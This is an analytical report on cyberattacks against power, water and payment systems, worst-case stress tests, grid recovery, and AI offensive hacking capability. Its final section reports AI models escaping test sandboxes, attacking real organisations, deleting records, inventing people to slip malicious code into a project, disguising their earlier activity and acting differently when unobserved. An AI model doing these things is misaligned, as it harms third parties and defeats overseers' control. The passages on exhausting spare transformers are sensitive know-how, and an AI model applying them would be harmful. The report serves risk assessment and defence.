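Press reports say an Iran-linked cyberattack shut down a small British power generator for four days in July 2026, much longer than any of the published Ukrainian outages, but there is no sign that any customer lost electricity. The rest of the grid could easily replace such a small source. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The government's statement did not name a culprit. Ministers responded by briefing energy companies on protecting their equipment, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

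European governments have linked Russia to several other attacks on single sites. Newsday lists a Swedish heating plant, a Norwegian dam where hackers affected the flow of water in April 2025, and a Danish water utility where an attack in 2024 left some houses without water.

In May 2021, Russian-speaking criminals seeking a ransom attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs one of the largest fuel pipelines in the United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, which led to fuel shortages in several East Coast states, and panic buying made them worse. The wider disruption came largely from the company's decision and drivers' reactions. Infrastructure analysts usually leave out these logical dependencies, which work through people's decisions.

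### Access that states have kept in reserve

Governments believe some states have more access to infrastructure than they have used. In February 2024, agencies from the United States and allied countries said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of some American infrastructure organisations for at least five years. They judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. American officials think a war over Taiwan could be such a crisis. China denies the accusation.

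An earlier case was an intrusion into a water system on Guam, an American territory with large military bases. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Microsoft detected the intrusion in late 2022 and that American intelligence agencies then attributed it to China. Officials worried about the bases and the civilian water supply.

Hidden access can become a threat before anyone uses it, but only if the other side knows about it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, had indirectly linked intrusions into American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. American officials present took this as an admission and a warning. But such a warning also gives the defenders a reason to search harder.

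Attackers' access does not last forever. Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that in August 2026 American authorities disrupted a Chinese-backed operation that had run for years. Court records describe hackers using compromised Internet-connected devices to target important sectors and federal agencies, including power companies and the Department of Energy. Such a campaign can serve spying as well as sabotage. Losing those devices makes the hackers' work harder, but does not by itself remove them from every network they have already entered.

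An intruder's presence is also weak evidence of what the intruder could do. The attacker at Poland's large heat plant had high-level access and plenty of time, and still failed. In Ukraine in 2015, three of the six organisations with intruders had no disruption, although the attackers may not have tried to cause any there. The number of companies a state has entered is therefore closer to an upper limit on the sites it could stop directly than to a forecast of how many it would stop.

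### What hitting many sites has added

In these attacks, the number of sites hit was a poor guide to how much service was lost. The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms disrupted more than 30 sites without cutting power to any customers, while the shutdown of one American pipeline caused fuel shortages in several states. The loss depended more on how many people relied on a site and whether anything could replace it in time.

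Attacking the Minnesota towns at the same time added little because they did not depend on each other. Each had its own stored water and operators, so the failures did not exhaust a shared reserve.

Hitting many systems at once did draw more attention. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many simultaneous targets with "operational impact". A 90-minute failure in one small town would hardly have made national news, but more than 30 affected systems in one state brought in the FBI and led to new bills in Congress. If the aim was psychological, as CSIS argues, the attackers achieved a lot with very little physical damage.

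The eight attacks in the table below are too few to rule out that coordination could achieve much more. If each had an independent 20% chance of knocking out an essential service across a whole country for several days, all eight would still fail to do so about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Most of the attackers were probably not attempting anything so large, so their failure to achieve it is even weaker evidence.

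The attacks also mostly disrupted only one kind of service each. NotPetya hit many sectors in Ukraine at once, but it damaged office computers much more than physical equipment. No known cyberattack has stopped power, telecommunications and fuel together for days in one country, so the record includes no direct test of the dependencies that did the most harm in accidents.

### Whether capable attackers have held back

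Ukraine is the strongest evidence against the idea that cyberattacks have caused only small losses because attackers held back. Russia has openly bombed Ukrainian power stations since 2022, so it probably wasn't trying to spare the grid from hackers. Yet its cyberattacks caused only short or local outages, and defenders stopped at least one larger attempt. Part of the reason may be that a state with missiles has less need of an operation that takes months to prepare and that a repair crew can undo in an afternoon. But that would mean hacking was the weaker weapon, not that Russia chose not to use a more damaging cyberattack.

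In Poland, the attacker clearly tried to do more harm than it did. It would not have launched the destructive program at the large heat plant if it had been holding back. Russia may still have limited its choice of targets to avoid a military response from NATO, but the technical evidence would not show that.

The evidence is mixed on whether Iran meant these attacks as a deliberately limited warning or they were close to the most it could do, the two possibilities Small Wars Journal sets out. The simple techniques and scattered, poorly defended targets fit the second better. So does the timing, because Iran had been at war for five months and had good reason to use any stronger capability it had ready. But CSIS points out that Iran's main leverage was its hold on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. With that option, Iran might have kept its best cyber capabilities for later.

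China is not known to have tried to use its hidden access to cause a large outage, and the obvious explanation is restraint. There is therefore little evidence about whether such an attack would work, and the failures of Russia and Iran are only indirect evidence about an attacker with years of preparation.

How much we can learn about a misaligned AI from a past failure depends on the reasons for that failure. States hold back partly because they fear retaliation, which may not deter an AI in the same way. They also hold back because an attack reveals their access to the target system, and an AI would have that problem too. Water towers, manual switches and generators that run without instructions would protect the public from any attacker, at least for a time. Defences that rely on the attacker making mistakes are less dependable if AI systems turn out to be more skilled than past attackers.

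| Attack | Sites hit | Service lost | Time to restore | Why the damage stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three distributors within half an hour | Power for about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Staff operated switches by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | One substation | About a fifth of Kyiv's night-time demand | Just over an hour | Manual switching; an attempt at physical damage apparently failed |
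| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies in dozens of countries within hours | Banking, shipping and office systems; Ukraine's grid stayed on | Days to weeks | It reached the limits of the networks open to it |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems on one network at once | Satellite Internet and remote contact with 5,800 turbines | Weeks for full recovery | The satellite was intact, and the turbines ran automatically |
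| Ukraine, October 2022 | One organisation's substations, during missile strikes | Some electricity; extent unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms, two heat plants and a manufacturer, in parallel | No loss of electricity or heat to customers | A short turbine outage at the smaller heat plant | Farms kept generating, software blocked one attack, and operators responded quickly |
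| US water, July 2026 | More than 100 systems targeted in a month, over 30 of them in Minnesota in two days | Water pressure in a few places, with some notices to boil water | About 90 minutes in Braham; longer manual operation elsewhere | Stored water, backups and manual control |
| British generator, July 2026 | One | None reported by customers | Four days, according to press reports | The rest of the grid covered the loss |

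## Stress tests and models of a worst case, and how long recovery takes

No cyberattack has stopped a whole country's power, telecommunications or payments for days, so studies of the consequences have to assume that an attack succeeds. They estimate the harm from a particular failure but provide little evidence about how likely that failure is. They are most useful for judging whether damage would persist despite efforts to repair it, which is one of the conditions for decisive leverage.

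### A bank that can receive money but not send it

American banks make large payments to each other through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve system that carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used 2018 records to work out what would happen if a cyberattack stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day. The bank would still receive payments, because they need no action by the recipient, so its balance would grow while other banks ran short of money.

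Eisenbach and colleagues count another bank as impaired if its reserves, the money in its own account at the Federal Reserve, end the day below this threshold:

Threshold = average reserves over the previous 30 days − 2 × their standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the reserves normally vary. Suppose a bank usually holds about $30 billion, with a standard deviation of $4 billion, so its threshold is $22 billion. If it makes all its usual payments but doesn't receive $10 billion it expected from the attacked bank, it ends the day with $20 billion and counts as impaired.

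On average, the attack impaired 6% of the other institutions, but these held about 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank's. This is because large banks mostly pay other large banks.

An impaired bank has not failed, and the one in the example still has two-thirds of its usual reserves. Across the system, the shortfall averaged $122 billion on the first day, or 5% to 7% of the reserves banks held in 2018. By the fifth day it reached $1 trillion, roughly half of those reserves. A one-day failure at one bank is therefore a serious nuisance, but a week-long failure could leave many banks unable to pay without help.

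These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the other banks keep paying as normal and the authorities do nothing. Eisenbach and colleagues also tried a version in which banks that miss expected payments hold back their own. This made the average impact only about 1% larger, but the withheld payments approached the value of one day of US GDP and could exceed 2.5 times that. Banks would keep more of their money if they learned of the problem early and stopped paying the attacked bank.

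In another version, the attack hits a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, and all its customers stop sending payments at the same time. Banks with 60% of the system's assets are impaired. That figure includes the customers, so it is not directly comparable with the 38%. The scenario shows how a common-cause failure could affect banks that have no financial dealings with each other.

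The same team, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), repeated the work with 2020 data in *When It Rains, It Pours*. They found that the impact was about 50% greater during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic than in the rest of that year. The five-day shortfall was also larger, at about $1.5 trillion. The estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve was supplying banks with large amounts of extra money.

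The one real test of the mechanism was a cyberattack lasting several days on a technology company that served American banks. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) found that banks that used the company had trouble sending payments, and the banks they would have paid ran short of funds, as the model predicts. But those banks borrowed or used their reserves, and the trouble spread no further.

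A shortage of this kind is relatively easy to relieve, because the missing money still exists and a central bank can lend more. The Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had damaged banks' buildings and communications in New York. Corrupted records are harder to fix, because lending doesn't restore a bank's records of how much each customer owns. In a 2022 stress test that assumed corrupted payment data, the Bank of England found that firms would have to weigh the harm of delay against the danger of restarting before they trusted their records.

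### Central banks and AI-enabled attacks

Central banks now expect more such failures because of AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, links the growing threat from cyber and operational risks partly to recent incidents that showed how hard AI agents are to align and control. The concern therefore includes AI systems that misbehave on their own, as well as criminals who use AI.

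Most official assessments are about human attackers. Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that advanced AI reduces the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. Yong adds that AI helps defenders discover flaws and respond to incidents faster. In a 2026 letter to Meg Hillier, chair of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee, the governor of the Bank of England named three uncertainties that would decide which side gains more: how quickly firms fix their weaknesses, how the technology develops, and how soon malicious users get the best models.

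Several institutions worry about shared suppliers, like the common provider in one version of the New York model. According to a summary by the trade body UK Finance (2026), the Bank of England warned in its July report that an attack on a shared provider, or a precautionary shutdown, could disrupt many firms at once. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also mentions heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

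British exercises have started to include these risks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the financial industry simulated the disruption of a global cloud computing provider in October 2026. Authorities scheduled a December exercise on coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable models). The Bank of England's 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how firms restore their services. The December exercise comes closest to a coordinated attack, but it covers the financial authorities, not the power or telephone companies that banks depend on.

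Few countries have a good substitute for electronic payments. In a survey of 25 central banks, 23 said that offline payment options were unavailable or limited (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Cash would cover some purchases, but cash machines need power and a data link, and many people carry very little of it.

### A long blackout in the United States

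*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, is the best-known estimate of losses from an attack on the American grid. In its scenario, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Some areas get electricity back within a day, while others wait for weeks.

*Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015), by the University of Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, models a blackout that it calls improbable but technically possible. The blackout would cost the American economy an estimated $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Canadian Underwriter (2015). The total includes damaged equipment, lost sales by electricity companies and other businesses, and indirect losses through supply chains. Insurers would pay up to $71.1 billion, according to the report. That is about 7% of the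 extreme total, and businesses, households and governments would bear the rest.

The scenario's crucial assumption is that the attack physically damages generators. If it only switched them off, as the attacks on Ukraine's substations switched off supply, most of the weeks-long outages and much of the cost would disappear.

A loss of $243 billion was about 1.3% of American GDP in 2015, and $1 trillion was about 5.5%. The smaller loss would be one of the costliest disasters in the country's history, but a rich state could pay for it. The larger loss is comparable to a severe recession. Neither would by itself leave the government unable to act. The Lloyd's scenario also includes a rise in deaths as health and safety systems fail, and water shortages as pumps stop. These could put more pressure on politicians than the financial loss.

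GridEx, a North American exercise held every two years, tests how people would respond to such an attack. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place from 18 to 20 November 2025. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SANS's *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* describes a coordinated attack by a hostile state, whereas RAND's exercise was about a rogue AI. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario also involved a sporting event, drones and military threats.

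NERC published its lessons from the exercise in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces two of the recommendations. The first is that American and Canadian military bases should work out with the industry how much reliable electricity the bases need. The second is that the organisations overseeing regional grids should communicate better with the council that links the industry's leaders to government. Both are relevant to leverage, because an attacker trying to delay a government's response would benefit if the armed forces did not know which civilian supplies they relied on.

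GridEx can suggest where cooperation would break down after an attack, but it can't show whether the attack would cause a blackout, because its planners script the damage and want to put participants under strain.

### Losing electricity and industry everywhere

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* models a more extreme case, in which electricity and industry fail on every continent. It lists solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, pandemics and cyberattacks as possible causes. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to present-day differences in crop yields around the world and used it to estimate what farmers would harvest without modern machinery, fertiliser, pesticides and powered irrigation.

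In the first year, farmers ration their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once these supplies run out, yields fall by 35% to 48%. Losses reach about 75% in some places with highly industrialised farming. Most African countries lose much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs today.

If yields fell by 40%, the food available to people could fall by less, because they could eat much of what now goes to animal feed and industry. Cassidy and colleagues (2013), in *Redefining Agricultural Yields*, calculated that 36% of the world's crop calories went to animal feed and another 9% to biofuel and other industrial uses. However, Moersdorf and colleagues estimate harvests, which would feed distant cities only if people could transport, store and mill the crops without the usual fuel and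 power.

Their result assumes that the failure is worldwide and that nobody repairs it for more than a year. Both assumptions go far beyond any recorded accident or attack. The Italian and Iberian blackouts stopped near national borders, and grids on different continents have no electrical connection that could carry a cascade between them. An attacker would need to do lasting damage to many separate grids. If it succeeded, it would also destroy the computer chip industry and the power supply that chips run on, so an AI that depended on either would probably be destroying itself.

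### Restarting a grid

How long a blackout lasts depends first on whether the equipment is intact. If it is, operators mainly have to solve the problem that a power station needs electricity before it can produce any. Its pumps, fans and controls normally run on power from the grid. A black start proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A few stations start on their own, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with batteries or small diesel generators.
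2. Operators use them to energise a line to a larger power station, which then starts its own equipment.
3. They connect customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand closely matched. If a block is too large, the frequency falls and the restored area can shut down again. Demand is also hard to predict, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start together.
4. Several restored areas grow separately as islands, each with its own generators and customers. To join two islands, operators first match their voltage and the timing of their alternating current.

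The Iberian grid recovered within 16 hours, but it had help from neighbouring grids that were still working. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The British system has never had a total shutdown, and these targets would be harder to meet if equipment were broken.

In September 2016, storms brought down transmission lines in South Australia and the whole state lost power. The state's black-start arrangements, meant to restart the grid without outside power, did not work as planned, and operators relied on electricity from neighbouring Victoria. They could restore 80% to 90% of demand by midnight, less than eight hours after the blackout began. Some customers in the north waited nearly two weeks for crews to build temporary lines.

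Islands can also serve as a fallback, since a region that can balance its own supply and demand for several days doesn't have to wait for a national restart. Some regions with enough generators can't do this, because many wind and solar farms follow the grid's frequency and cannot set it.

A restart also depends on working communications. Participants in the 2021 GridEx VI exercise found that a complex attack "severely strained" communications and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. Grid companies often have private networks with their own backup power, but that power has to last until the restart is complete.

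Fuel becomes the limit in longer blackouts. A hospital generator with a 72-hour tank uses less than a quarter of its fuel in a 16-hour blackout, but it stops on the fourth day unless someone delivers more diesel.

Manual operation has a similar limit. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site around the clock takes nearly five people if each works 36 hours a week. Running 30 sites by hand would take about 140 people. A company that normally controls its sites from one room may not employ that many people who know the equipment.

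### Hours, weeks and years

Large transformers are the best-known example of equipment that takes years to replace. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes and are often designed for one specific site. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported in 2024 that buyers waited 80 to 210 weeks (about one and a half to four years) for large transformers.

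A damaged transformer does not always cause a long blackout. In 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a California substation. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and the repairs took 27 days. Utilities also keep and share spares. In a 2012 trial, American government and industry teams moved a modular replacement transformer from Missouri to Texas and had it working within a week.

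Spare transformers speed up recovery until they run out. If utilities share ten suitable spares and lose eight transformers, the delay is mostly transport and installation. If they lose 30, then 20 sites have to wait for factories, ration power or reroute it. Overlapping attacks gain the most when they exhaust the spares, because a manufacturer might need years to refill the stock.

| Time to recover | Typical loss | What recovery requires | What could prolong it |
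|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to a few days | Open switches, a grid shutdown without damage, a failed payment system with sound records | Staff on site, a black start, loans from a central bank | Loss of communications, or an attacker who still has access |
| Weeks to months | Wiped computers, corrupted records, fallen lines, damaged generators | Clean backups, specialist crews and spare parts | Too few crews, no outside help, shortages of fuel |
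| A year or more | Many destroyed transformers or other custom-built equipment | Factories, heavy transport and skilled installers | Loss of the factories' own power, or competing orders from several countries |

Damage in the last row is the most likely to outlast a government's ability to respond, but only if it covers most of a country. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, the last customers waited about 11 months for power. A study for the island's government attributed nearly 3,000 deaths to the storm and the months that followed. The government kept functioning, though it had help from a mainland whose grid, ports and factories were working.

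The outcome of a nationwide loss of infrastructure lasting several weeks is uncertain. Officials, soldiers and engineers can work from protected sites with their own generators, but they need food, fuel and some way to reach their families. Their ability to respond would probably decline gradually, though faster if neighbouring countries had the same emergency. No public model estimates when that ability would become too weak to matter.

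No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed large transformers across a country. Estimates of recovery time usually assume that the attack has ended, but an intruder that stayed in the control systems could undo repairs, so an outage that takes six hours to fix could keep recurring. Whether the intruder was a human group or an AI, it would have to keep its access while every defender searched for it. Operators could disconnect the affected computers and work by hand, as they did in Ukraine, for as long as they had enough staff.

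### How much weight a worst case deserves

Worst-case studies are easily mistaken for forecasts. British insurers must be able to survive events with a 1-in-200 chance in any year, and Lloyd's and Cambridge placed their scenario within that range. Experience can hardly confirm or refute such a figure, because ten years without the event would be 95% likely if its yearly chance were 1 in 200 and 99.5% likely if it were 1 in 2,000.

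This is a good reason not to use the scenarios as evidence that an attack is likely, but it matters less to someone deciding how many transformers to store or how long a telephone network's batteries should last. That person needs to know what a failure would require and can judge its probability separately.

Critics also point out that the simplest models leave out how people adapt. In the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, for example, banks found other sources of money and contained the problem. But people's reactions can also make the damage worse, so models that leave them out do not always exaggerate it. In the New York model, a bank that holds back payments protects itself but harms other banks. Similarly, drivers who filled their tanks during the Colonial Pipeline shutdown worsened the shortage.

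Some of these worst cases are also too mild in one respect, because other sectors keep working. In the New York model, the banks have electricity and telephones throughout. A combined failure could take longer to repair than any one of the failures would alone, if technicians can't restore the payment system without power and grid crews can't coordinate without telephones. Adding up the published losses for each sector would leave out the effect of that delay.

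Choosing what to measure is the harder problem. Lost GDP, impaired banks and smaller harvests measure harm to a society, but not how far its government can still act.

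## What AI systems can now do against infrastructure, in tests and in real incidents

Cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this to three difficulties for attackers: predicting what their operations will do, working within complex classification structures (the rules on who may know a government's secrets), and finding enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that the shortage of experts has limited attackers most, and that AI will mainly relieve that shortage.

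If so, AI could make large attacks possible without making their results predictable. Unpredictable results would be a problem for a misaligned AI that wanted concessions from a government, because it would have to threaten a particular harm and be able to stop it.

### The shortage of experts

Even a large state can run short of skilled hackers. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as Russia used up its initial technical resources.

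In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise. In a randomised trial at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026, they gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges, including three attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half could use leading AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

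On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. But the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, whom they divided again by skill.

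Some of the same team reached a very different conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026). They gave the same challenges to AI agents, which carry out the steps themselves instead of advising a person. The agents used Claude models available in April 2026 and solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The agents' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process stalled.

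The two results are compatible. In the trial, a person had to understand the AI's advice and act on it, and the follow-up removed that bottleneck. The follow-up also used newer models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change. It had no control group, but one was hardly necessary to show that agents could do what nearly all the people in the trial had failed to do.

These challenges are small exercises on undefended systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned the trial, also uses two larger simulated networks, one representing a company's office network and one that includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the office network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates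 that the network's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. The model failed to complete the industrial network, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack operational technology.

A newer version of the same model then completed the office network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No model had completed the industrial network before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on the industrial network could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. In both simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

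AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded the faster trend and succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

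The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. The work took 41 hours in total for the browser and less than 12 for the operating system.

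An outside test found more limited abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. The average success rate on longer operations rose from 27% to 59%. But Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets" and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. These results may differ from OpenAI's partly because the two companies define "hardened" differently. OpenAI also let Astra divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are helpers directed by the main agent. Neither company reports a test against a power station or a water plant.

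Even the longer tests involve far less work than a national campaign would. Just Security estimates that cyber operations begin to have strategic effects when tens of experienced hackers work for several months with a budget of at least $1 million. Thirty people working 160 hours a month for three months would put in 14,400 hours, about 700 times as many as AISI's office network requires. Copies of an AI could share this work, but the published tests don't show how well they would manage a plan of that size.

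### From a plan to a damaged plant

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes a planning test by Frenos, which sells security products and so benefits commercially from concern about such attacks. Frenos researchers gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a particular objective. The study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

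Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the strongest American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the best planners are available to the public.

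The 90% figure is the success rate for plans, and a good plan can still fail in a real plant. The plan may rely on outdated information. Plants that do the same job may have different equipment and manual procedures, and an outsider may not know which safety devices will stop a process before it causes damage. Staff may also notice a problem and intervene. A simulation, by contrast, contains only what its designers put into it and has a clear test of success.

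A plant can stop without the public losing service if the rest of the system covers the loss, as happened with the small British generator in July 2026. To predict the harm, an attacker would therefore need to understand both the plant and the system around it.

Not knowing how the machinery works has been a real barrier for attackers. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) discusses the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, of which only a handful reached the machinery. At an Israeli food producer, the intruder understood refrigeration well enough to destroy equipment, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A program designed to sabotage Israeli water plants failed because of a programming error, and its makers had never finished the part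 meant to cause the damage.

AI may supply some of the missing knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified person used Claude and GPT models to break into nine Mexican government bodies. One was Monterrey's water utility, where the attacker was looking for data to steal. Claude identified a connection to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target, but reasonable basic security stopped the attempt to get through it. Investigators found no sign that the attacker ever saw the equipment. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* calls this the first documented AI-assisted attack on an industrial environment. Dragos, like Frenos, sells security products.

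In the Monterrey case, the AI did only the easiest part, which was recognising that a connection led to a water system. That requires much less knowledge than predicting how the system will respond to interference. Help Net Security treats the case as the point where the knowledge gap began to close, and that may still be true.

Some researchers doubt that AI helps attackers much. An essay in Lawfare argues that automation lets hackers do more, and faster, but finds little evidence that it makes their operations more effective. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* adds that AI can make an attack less predictable and easier to detect, and that models are poor at creativity and deception. Astra's discovery of unknown flaws is hard to reconcile with the claim about creativity. None of these tests refutes the point about unpredictability, because none measured whether a model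 could forecast the physical results of an attack.

Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service. An AI that operators had put in charge of a plant would know far more about it than an intruder would, because it would have the plant's records and readings. The published tests provide little evidence about that case.

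### When models entered real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

This led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. In all four incidents, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a piece of data. The model was told it had no Internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other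 case as serious.

| Claude model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has given only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
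| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's systems | First took the Internet for a replica, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after a fuller investigation found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other was recklessness, in which a model continues a task despite possible harm.

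Some of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records. When researchers added clues that the setting was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the clues were unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

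Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. Their lower rate therefore doesn't reliably predict what they would do in a real system.

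According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, in which a model under development entered a third party's system because an independent testing company had made a configuration error. None of these accounts mentions an interruption to power, water, telecommunications or payments.

AISI also had an incident, although it had given its agents Internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the ten, about 21% of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the other. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people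 to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### What the incidents reveal about intent

The models in these incidents were pursuing goals people had given them, but by means those people would have rejected. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI also attributes its agents' conduct to trying to complete the challenge. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

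This is evidence of recklessness and of deception to finish a task, but not of an attempt to gain power. The difference matters for leverage because a reckless AI that disrupted a utility blocking its goal would have no reason to demand anything from a government. The damage would resemble an accident, and operators could end it by stopping the AI.

Researchers have few ways to discover a model's intent. They mostly read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which can be incomplete or misleading. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

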